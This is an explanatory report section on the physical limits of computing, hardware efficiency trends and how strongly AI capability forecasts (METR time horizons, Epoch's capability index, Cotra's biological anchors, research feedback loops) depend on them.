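Quantum mechanics also limits speed. A physical system with energy E needs at least πħ/(2E) seconds to change into a clearly different state, so it can perform at most 2E/(πħ) operations a second. In 2000, the physicist Seth Lloyd applied this limit to a one-kilogram, one-litre "ultimate laptop". If all of its mass became energy available for computing, E would be mc², or 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, and the limit would be 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. In the 1960s, Hans Bremermann had reached a similar limit of mc²/h, where h is Planck's constant. For one kilogram, this is 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits a second, exactly a quarter of Lloyd's figure.

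Under the storage limit that Jacob Bekenstein proposed in 1981, a sphere of radius R that contains energy E can hold at most 2πRE/(ħc ln 2) bits, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and c is the speed of light. For a kilogram in a one-litre sphere, that is about 1.6 × 10⁴² bits. Lloyd's laptop would hold far fewer, around 10³¹, because it would consist mostly of radiation at several hundred million degrees.

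According to *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary of an October 2026 article in MIT Technology Review, current technology is about 35 orders of magnitude from the physical limit on speed and less than six from the Landauer limit on energy. Simple calculations reproduce both figures. Lloyd's figure is 3.6 × 10³⁴ times Blackwell Ultra's peak of 1.5 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. A switch that uses a femtojoule (10⁻¹⁵ joules) uses 350,000 times the Landauer limit, a gap of 5.5 orders of magnitude.

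The article reasonably describes the gap in speed as the hardest to close. If every operation of Lloyd's laptop erased one bit at room temperature, it would give off about 4,000 times as much power as the Sun. Its operations would therefore have to be almost perfectly reversible, and it would also have to contain a nuclear explosion. Lloyd also estimated that a kilogram of ordinary matter could perform about 10⁴⁰ operations a second if its atoms stored the bits and the forces between the atoms did the calculating. That reduces the gap to 24 orders of magnitude, but nobody can control individual atoms in this way on such a scale either.

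### Converting gaps into years

Closing a gap of a factor of G takes log₂ G doublings. The table uses three doubling times from earlier in the report. Operations per joule have doubled every 1.6 years in Nvidia's data-centre chips and about every 2.5 years in general-purpose chips since 2000. TSMC's announced manufacturing improvements alone would double operations per joule every six or seven years.

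| Gap | Doublings | At 1.6 years each | At 2.5 years each | At 6.5 years each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40-fold (low estimate for CMOS) | 5.3 | 9 years | 13 years | 35 years |
| 200-fold (central estimate) | 7.6 | 12 years | 19 years | 50 years |
| 1,000-fold (high estimate) | 10 | 16 years | 25 years | 65 years |
| A million-fold (Landauer limit) | 20 | 32 years | 50 years | 130 years |
| 10³⁵-fold (Lloyd's laptop) | 116 | 186 years | 291 years | 756 years |

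The last row is only an illustration, since it concerns speed, and no rate of growth is likely to last for centuries.

If the true limit is ten times higher than estimated, chips would reach it only 8 years later, after 3.3 more doublings at 2.5 years each. That is 3 percent of the wait for Lloyd's laptop but more than 40 percent of the wait for the CMOS limit, so the uncertainty in Ho and colleagues' estimate matters for forecasts of the 2040s. The doubling time matters even more, since changing it from 2.5 to 6.5 years moves the central date by 30 years.

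The table also assumes that growth continues at full speed until it reaches the limit. On a logistic curve with a 200-fold gap and an initial doubling time of 2.5 years, a chip would reach only half the limit after 19 years and 90 percent of it after 27.

Energy limits how cheap computing can get, even if chips cost nothing. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a dollar buys 36 million joules, enough for 5 × 10¹⁹ 16-bit operations at the H100's efficiency. An H100 bought for $30,000 and run at peak speed for five years delivers about 5 × 10¹⁸ operations per dollar, electricity included. Cheaper manufacturing alone could improve price-performance only about 11-fold. If efficiency also rose to Ho and colleagues' central estimate of its limit, the total improvement could reach about 2,200-fold, or 11 doublings. At the 1.74-year doubling time that Epoch AI found for AI chips, that would take 19 years.

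### What limits can and cannot tell a forecaster

The size of these gaps shows only that physics does not forbid further growth. Someone still has to find a way to build the next generation at a price that customers will pay. Some academics have used purely physical limits to give Moore's law hundreds more years, as the computer scientist Igor Markov noted in a *Nature* review, according to a press report carried by MacSurfer. But the same report says that none of the earlier slowdowns in processors happened because manufacturers ran into hard physical limits. Clock speeds stalled near 5 GHz because of heat, although quantum mechanics would have allowed far higher speeds. MIT Technology Review's article lists other trends that have slowed, including the density of magnetic storage and the capacity of optical fibre, and still places the ultimate limits far away.

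The existence of limits also doesn't show that a slowdown is already under way. Physics World argues that progress in computing is approaching saturation because of fundamental limits. Every exponential does have to end, but growth towards a ceiling hardly slows while the ceiling is still far away. If progress in chips has already slowed, the cause must be a closer constraint, such as the 60-millivolt slope or the cost of factories, and the evidence has to come from measurements like Koomey's transistor counts.

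People have also often announced the end of Moore's law too early. *Moore's Law, AI, and the pace of progress* accepts that the law will end, but argues that this record should make readers cautious about new warnings that are no better justified than earlier ones. In Georgia Tech's *Engineering Next-Gen Computing*, the electrical engineer Suman Datta likewise calls it "a false narrative" that density has stopped increasing. He is right, but density would still be increasing if it doubled every ten years instead of every two or three. The record of false alarms is also selective, because it concerns the number of transistors, which kept growing after clock speeds had stopped rising.

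## How much does a forecast of AI capability depend on the hardware trend?

For the next few years, a forecast of AI capability depends much less on the hardware trend than on spending and algorithms. Companies have increased training compute mainly by spending more, and better chips have supplied about a quarter of the growth. Once spending growth slows, probably by the early 2030s, chips will supply a larger share, and the forecast will depend heavily on whether they keep improving exponentially or improve more slowly.

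### Where the growth in training compute comes from

The November 2026 update of Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and that training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year. The compute a company can buy equals its spending times price-performance. Multiplying 3.5 by 1.49, the annual growth factor Epoch AI found for the price-performance of AI chips, gives 5.2, close to the measured total. On a logarithmic scale, the two contributions add up (1.25 + 0.40 = 1.65), so spending accounts for 76 percent of the growth and hardware for 24 percent.

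| Case | Growth per year | Doubling time | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured trend | 5-fold | 5.2 months | 3,100-fold |
| Price-performance doubles every three years | 4.4-fold | 5.6 months | 1,700-fold |
| Price-performance stops improving | 3.5-fold | 6.6 months | 530-fold |
| Spending stays flat | 1.49-fold | 1.7 years | 7-fold |
| Spending stays flat, price-performance doubles every three years | 1.26-fold | 3 years | 3-fold |

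As long as spending keeps growing at its recent rate, a slowdown in price-performance growth from 49 to 26 percent a year lengthens the doubling time of training compute by about two weeks. If spending is flat, the same slowdown lengthens the doubling time from 1.7 to 3 years.

The split is approximate, partly because the compute trend starts in 2020 and the chip trend in 2023. Epoch AI also gives a 90 percent interval of four- to sixfold for the growth in training compute. At fourfold, with costs still rising 3.5-fold, hardware would have contributed only 14 percent a year.

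Estimates of how fast training costs are growing also differ. *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months* (Cottier and Rahman, 2024) gives a rate equivalent to 2.8-fold a year. *The price of the frontier* (Poleg) charts Epoch AI's estimates for the most expensive run to date, which rose roughly tenfold between GPT-4 in 2023 and July 2026, or only about twofold a year. If spending doubles each year, hardware's share of the growth rises to more than a third. But companies have disclosed little about their training runs since 2024, so the chart may be missing the most expensive ones.

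Longer training runs also add compute. The costs Poleg charts include only the share of a chip's life that a run uses, so a run that lasts twice as long costs twice as much. Spending so measured already includes the extra compute from longer runs, even though the company doesn't have to buy more chips to get it. Run length cannot keep growing for long, because a run that takes years would finish with outdated methods.

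The table also treats spending and hardware as independent. If chips stopped improving, companies might spend less because each dollar bought less progress, or more because they could no longer wait for cheaper chips.

### How long can spending keep growing?

Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in a single quarter, an annual rate of about $40 billion. If that grew fourfold every year, it would pass $30 trillion, roughly the annual output of the United States, in less than five years. Spending growth therefore has to slow by the early 2030s, and it could slow much sooner. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI companies pay for much of their computing with investors' money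 instead of revenue, so they depend on what investors expect.

Chip production is already growing more slowly than training compute. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. If the largest training run grows fivefold a year while chip sales grow 2.5-fold, the share of the world's AI chips that run needs doubles every year. Starting from 1 percent, the share would reach 100 percent in less than seven years.

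The largest data centres are also projected to grow more slowly than the trend in training compute. The largest one known, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100 chips. If it ran at 40 percent of its peak 16-bit speed for 100 days, it would perform about 5 × 10^27 operations, ten times as many as the largest known training run, Grok 4's. At fivefold growth a year, training compute would increase tenfold in about 17 months. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, about 14 months after the November update. That is 2.5 times the computing power of Colossus 2, while training compute would grow 6.5-fold over the same 14 months if the trend held. To stay on trend, companies would have to train across several sites or for longer.

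Electricity is another limit. If training compute grows fivefold a year, runs stay the same length and chips become 55 percent more energy-efficient each year, as Nvidia's have, a run needs 3.2 times as much power every year. At that rate, the power needed would rise from one gigawatt, about the capacity of today's largest data centres, to 350 gigawatts in five years. The United States uses about 500 gigawatts on average. Epoch AI estimates that companies can build a gigawatt-scale data centre in about two years, provided the local community accepts it. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Where power is scarcer than money, a forecast depends more on operations per joule than on operations per dollar.

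To see when the hardware trend starts to matter, suppose spending on the largest training run grows 3.5-fold a year until 2030 and 10 percent a year after that. The largest run would then cost about 150 times as much in 2030 as in 2026, rising from hundreds of millions of dollars to tens of billions. The table shows training compute relative to 2026 for three rates of hardware progress.

| Price-performance | 2030 | 2040 |
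|---|---|---|
| Grows 49 percent a year | 740 | 103,000 |
| Doubles every 3.5 years | 330 | 6,200 |
| Doubles every seven years | 220 | 1,600 |

In 2030 the fastest case is 3.3 times as high as the slowest, a gap equal to only nine months of growth at the present rate. By 2040 the fastest case is 66 times as high. The slowest case doesn't reach the fastest case's mid-2031 level until 2040.

At first, the shape of the hardware curve matters even less than its growth rate. The hypothetical curves compared earlier differed by at most a factor of 1.4 after five years. While training compute grows fivefold a year, that difference moves the forecast date by at most two and a half months. The shape becomes important once spending grows no faster than price-performance and the forecast extends ten years or more beyond that point.

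### From compute to capability

Capability generally rises by roughly the same amount each time compute is multiplied by the same factor, rather than in proportion to compute. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many tests into a single score, shows this pattern. Cunningham and colleagues use a slope of about 4.5 ECI points per doubling of compute, or 15 per tenfold increase. For comparison, they report that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7 and 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025.

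Better algorithms have a similar effect, because they reduce the compute needed to reach a given score. Researchers multiply training compute by algorithmic efficiency to get "effective compute". If training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, the predicted gain is 6.5 × (ln 5 + ln 3) = 17.6 points a year. Without hardware progress, it would be 6.5 × (ln 3.5 + ln 3) = 15.3 points, or 13 percent less. The formula is only a rough guide. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and that models without step-by-step reasoning have gained only 6 points a year.

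Scores on a single test behave differently because they cannot exceed 100 percent. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that scores follow an S-curve when plotted against the logarithm of compute. On that curve, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same factor. If that factor is three, a score of 50 percent rises to 75, then to 90 and then to 96. The score on one test can therefore flatten while the underlying ability improves steadily.

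Hardware also affects the cost of using a finished model. Gundlach and colleagues compared test results with the cost of running the tests between April 2024 and November 2025. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, about half of the measured progress coincided with higher spending per test. The cost of running the best models rose 3- to 18-fold a year, while the cost of reaching a fixed score fell 5- to 10-fold for the most economical models. Cheaper chips let a company buy more computation for each answer, which a forecast based only on training compute does not take into account.

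The estimate of algorithmic progress is the weakest part of these calculations. Cunningham and colleagues list figures from 1.5-fold a year, for small models, to tenfold a year, and some of the measured progress may depend on growth in compute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an online essay from February 2026, explains how this can happen. Suppose an algorithm is N times as efficient as its predecessor in the small models of 2018 but 10N times as efficient in the large models of 2025. Even if nobody improved the algorithm after 2018, a researcher comparing models across those years would measure a further tenfold gain in efficiency, or 39 percent a year, because compute had grown.

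Training a model as good as GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019 and $73 seven years later. The essay also attributes this 600-fold saving to cheaper hardware (6-fold), better training data (8-fold), better learning algorithms (5-fold) and better use of the chips (2.5-fold). These factors are guesses by someone who claims no expertise in training such models. By these guesses, hardware accounts for 28 percent of the saving on a logarithmic scale, close to its share of the growth in training compute.

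Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example of algorithms that depend on scale. In it, capability equals training compute T multiplied by the smaller of T and algorithmic efficiency A. Better algorithms therefore raise capability only until A equals T. After that, capability is T², and only more compute can raise it.

### What happens if compute growth slows?

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, make this dependence explicit. They forecast the time horizon, a measure developed by the AI evaluation organisation METR. It is the length of the software tasks that an AI system completes half the time, measured by how long the tasks take skilled people. Their model has two equations:

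Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is the compute used for training, A is algorithmic efficiency and E is the compute used for experiments. In the second equation, researchers discover better algorithms by running experiments. λ measures how much running more experiments helps, and β measures how much harder it becomes to find new ideas.

If E grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that rate. Whitfill and colleagues assume that training and experimental compute grow together and that F is a power law with exponent γ. The result is:

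growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of compute

Estimates of about 0.45 for γ and 0.95 for λ/β give a multiplier of 0.89. This fits OpenAI's record since 2018, in which compute and time horizons grew at almost the same rate. Halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon, because algorithmic progress slows along with the growth of training compute.

If hardware stopped improving and spending kept growing at its current pace, the continuous growth rate of compute would fall by 22 percent, from ln 5 to ln 3.5. A time horizon that had doubled every seven months would then double every nine months. If spending stayed flat and hardware kept improving, it would double every 28 months.

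To test the power law, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models in each family used nearly the same algorithms, so differences in compute should explain most of the differences in horizon. On logarithmic axes, a single slope explained 91 percent of the variation within the families, or 95 percent after a correction for inefficient choices of model size. But the gains levelled off somewhat in the largest models, and most of the horizons were estimates from other tests.

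One forecast uses OpenAI's projected spending, which implies that compute growth will slow from about 2028. The slowdown delays a one-month horizon, at which AI completes half of the tasks that take a person a month, from 2029 to 2033. At an 80 percent success rate, the delay is seven years, because the horizon starts lower and more of its growth falls in the slow period. If the gains from compute keep diminishing, as results from the largest models suggest, even a one-week horizon at 50 percent is delayed by seven years instead of two.

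The forecast assumes that operations per dollar will keep rising at their 2018–2025 rate, so a hardware slowdown would cause further delay. It also assumes that algorithmic progress is limited by compute for experiments, not by the number of researchers. When Whitfill and colleagues added human researchers to the model, halving compute growth reduced horizon growth by about 45 percent instead of 50 percent. The error would be larger if AI systems could find better algorithms without more compute, which the basic model assumes they can't do.

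### Cotra's forecast of 2020

An older forecast shows how errors in different inputs affect the predicted date. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, wrote a draft report, *Forecasting Transformative AI from Biological Anchors*, that gives a probabilistic model of when powerful AI might appear (AXRP podcast interview with Cotra, 2021). Like Moravec and Kurzweil, Cotra used the brain as a yardstick, but she estimated the compute needed to train a human-level system as well as to run one.

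She considered several possible requirements, or anchors. The largest, about 10^45 operations, was an estimate of all the calculation done by animal brains during evolution. She then projected spending, operations per dollar and algorithmic efficiency, and calculated when a company could afford each requirement. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, which compares her assumptions with those from a forecasting tournament, lists operations per dollar in 2025 among the hardware inputs. In her projection, operations per dollar grew exponentially from that starting point and later levelled off.

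*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reviews how these inputs fared. Cotra's projections for spending and price-performance were close to what happened, but she left out longer training runs. Her largest error was in algorithms. She assumed they would improve by about 30 percent a year, while later estimates put the improvement at about 200 percent, a tripling each year. Her main source had found that the compute needed to match one image-recognition model halved every 16 months, and she assumed slower progress for more general systems. She also warned that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main input.

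A simplified calculation shows the effect. The essay describes the distance from GPT-3 to the average requirement as about 12 orders of magnitude. With training compute growing 3.6-fold a year, the figure the essay uses, the time needed is 12 × ln 10 divided by the growth rate of effective compute:

| Assumption | Growth of effective compute per year | Years to gain 12 orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
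| Algorithms improve threefold | 10.8-fold | 12 |
| The same, but hardware price-performance is frozen | 7.2-fold | 14 |
| Algorithms improve by 30 percent | 4.7-fold | 18 |

Freezing hardware delays the date by about two years, and Cotra's error about algorithms delays it by six. Her own median date was even later, around 2050, because her growth rates were not constant and some of her anchors were much higher. Another analyst, John Crox, put newer estimates into a successor to her model and got a date of about 2030.

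In a well-known criticism, the blogger Nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's conclusion simply followed from assuming that computing would keep getting cheaper. The essay replies that the assumption hardly mattered, because human-level AI now seems likely to arrive before the hardware trend breaks. That holds only if AI does arrive that early. If the computing required is much more than 12 orders of magnitude above GPT-3's, companies will run out of money to spend before they reach it, and further progress will depend on algorithms and on whether hardware reaches a limit.

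### A break in the capability trend, or a curve?

The same question arises for AI capability as for hardware, where the data were not enough to tell a break in the trend from steady acceleration. METR's time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. In its January 2026 update, METR (2026) found a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

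Part of the difference comes from new measurements. With METR's older set of tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. The new set lowered the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent and raised those of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 55 and 11 percent. Lowering the early values and raising the later ones made the trend line steeper, even though the models had not changed.

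The faster pace has nevertheless produced better forecasts than the slower one. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), starts an example forecast from the 39-minute horizon of OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024. With a doubling time of 218 days, it predicts a one-month horizon, about 167 working hours, after 4.8 years. The same trend gives nearly three hours by March 2026. METR's page of new results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, lists Claude Mythos Preview, which METR tested that month, at 16 hours or more. That is at least 4.6 doublings in 15 months, or at least one about every 100 days.

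METR considers horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so we can't yet tell from newer models whether the pace has continued. Going from 16 hours to one month requires 3.4 more doublings, which would take two years at the old pace of seven months each, or ten months at 89 days each. If hardware stopped improving and Whitfill and colleagues' model were correct, these times would lengthen to about 30 and 13 months. Over this range, the forecast depends more on which capability trend is used than on whether hardware keeps improving.

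The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that published the scenario *AI 2027*, has argued that the doubling times should keep shrinking. An AI that could do any intellectual work a person can would complete tasks of any length, so its horizon would be infinite. An exponential never reaches infinity, so the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. The group also expects each doubling to require fewer new skills than the one before. Moving from tasks of a few seconds to tasks of a few hours requires learning to plan, but someone who can manage a one-year project needs to learn little more to manage a two-year one.

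If the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the last, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. With a constant doubling time of four months, it would double only ten times in that period. The two curves are close at first. Starting from 16 hours, the horizon reaches one month after 12 months if doubling times shrink and after 13.5 months if they stay constant. Whether doubling times shrink therefore has little effect on near-term forecasts, but a large effect on forecasts of when AI might replace people on very long projects.

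A horizon that eventually becomes infinite need not start accelerating soon. It could grow exponentially for years first, or its doubling time could lengthen for a while because compute growth slows. The 10 percent figure is also an assumption, and at 5 percent the horizon would become infinite after 80 months instead of 40. METR's paper points out that an AI with an infinite horizon would not be arbitrarily capable. It would only be able to complete tasks however long they took people. Steady improvement in ability could therefore look like runaway growth when measured in hours.

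A single break in 2024 would also explain the data. That year OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Companies also began to train these models by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct solutions. If progress sped up because companies moved compute into this kind of training, progress should slow again once the training takes up a large share of the total compute.

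Epoch AI describes a change of slope in its capability index. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the highest score has risen in a straight line by 14 points a year. If each doubling of the time horizon corresponds to a fixed number of points (about 3.4 at 89 days per doubling), a straight line on the index means a constant doubling time. If the doubling time were shrinking, the line would curve upwards, and Epoch AI does not report such a curve.

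However, two years of scores are too few to rule out a slight curve, and the index has no natural unit. Cunningham and colleagues, for instance, define capability as e raised to the power of the ECI score, which turns the straight line into an exponential. Changing the scale can straighten a smooth curve or bend a straight line, but it cannot remove an abrupt break. The straightness of the line is therefore weaker evidence for a break than the timing of the change, which came close to the arrival of reasoning models.

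### Could AI speed up the hardware trend?

So far, the calculations have treated hardware progress as independent of AI. If AI systems took over chip research, better chips would allow more and better AI researchers, who could then improve the chips further. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, ask whether this loop would make progress accelerate. They define r as the number of times a technology's performance doubles when the cumulative research on it doubles. Progress accelerates if r is greater than 1.

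Suppose r is 4, so doubling cumulative research makes chips 2^4 = 16 times as good. The next doubling takes twice as much work, but if the AI researchers' output rises in proportion to chip performance, they work 16 times as fast and finish in an eighth of the time. If r were 1, they would have twice as much work and do it twice as fast, so every doubling would take equally long.

Davidson and colleagues start with an r of about 5 for operations per dollar. Figures from Bloom and colleagues give nearly the same value, 5.1, because the number of transistors grew 35 percent a year while research grew 6.8 percent. Davidson and colleagues reduce r to 3 because human thinking is only part of the input to chip research. They then double it because better hardware also allows more capable models to be trained, and lower it to about 4 because the easiest improvements are gone. They estimate a roughly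 65 percent chance that the chip-research loop alone would sustain acceleration, assuming full automation and no delays from regulation or other human constraints. The chance is about 50 percent for software alone and 80 percent for chip production alone, where robots would build the factories.

Davidson and colleagues call their paper a rough research note, and they accept that r must fall as chips approach physical limits. Those limits may be close, since the central estimate for silicon chips leaves room for only a 200-fold gain in energy efficiency, or 7.6 doublings. If r stayed at 4 for energy efficiency too, researchers would reach the limit after less than two doublings of cumulative research. The loop could therefore make hardware reach its limit sooner without raising that limit, and progress would follow a steeper S-curve.

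The example also assumes that better chips are available immediately. A new design helps only after a factory has made it in large quantities, and a new factory takes three to five years to reach mass production. AI could improve designs for existing production lines sooner, but some of the largest design gains, such as those from lower-precision numbers and tensor cores, are nearly used up.

Cunningham and colleagues examine whether the software loop already sustains itself, meaning that AI progress would keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and the amount of compute stayed fixed. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

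return to research × gain in research effort per ECI point × 6.5 > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both triple each year, so the return is 1. For the loop to sustain itself, each one-point rise in ECI then has to increase research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15 percent. They estimate the actual increase from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said that AI had made them four times as productive. Spread over the 16 points gained since early 2025, that is (ln 4)/16, or about 9 percent per point. This is only 56 percent of the required increase, so the loop is not self-sustaining.

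The conclusion depends heavily on both inputs. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high, and a twofold gain in productivity would give only 4 percent per point. But if algorithms improve tenfold a year, the highest estimate they list, the return to research is ln 10/ln 3 = 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7 percent, so the reported 9 percent would be enough. They also expect the gain per point to be rising, since AI now does more of the research than it did in 2025.

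Their calculation leaves out chip research and the extra chips that AI companies can buy as their revenue grows. They expect these economic loops to work more slowly than software and have not yet estimated how strong the loops are. Their result therefore does not directly test Davidson and colleagues' estimate for hardware. The hardware loop is unlikely to have a large effect on a forecast to 2030, even if r is as high as 4, because factories take time to build. In a forecast for the 2040s, the loop could matter as much as the choice between an exponential and an S-curve.
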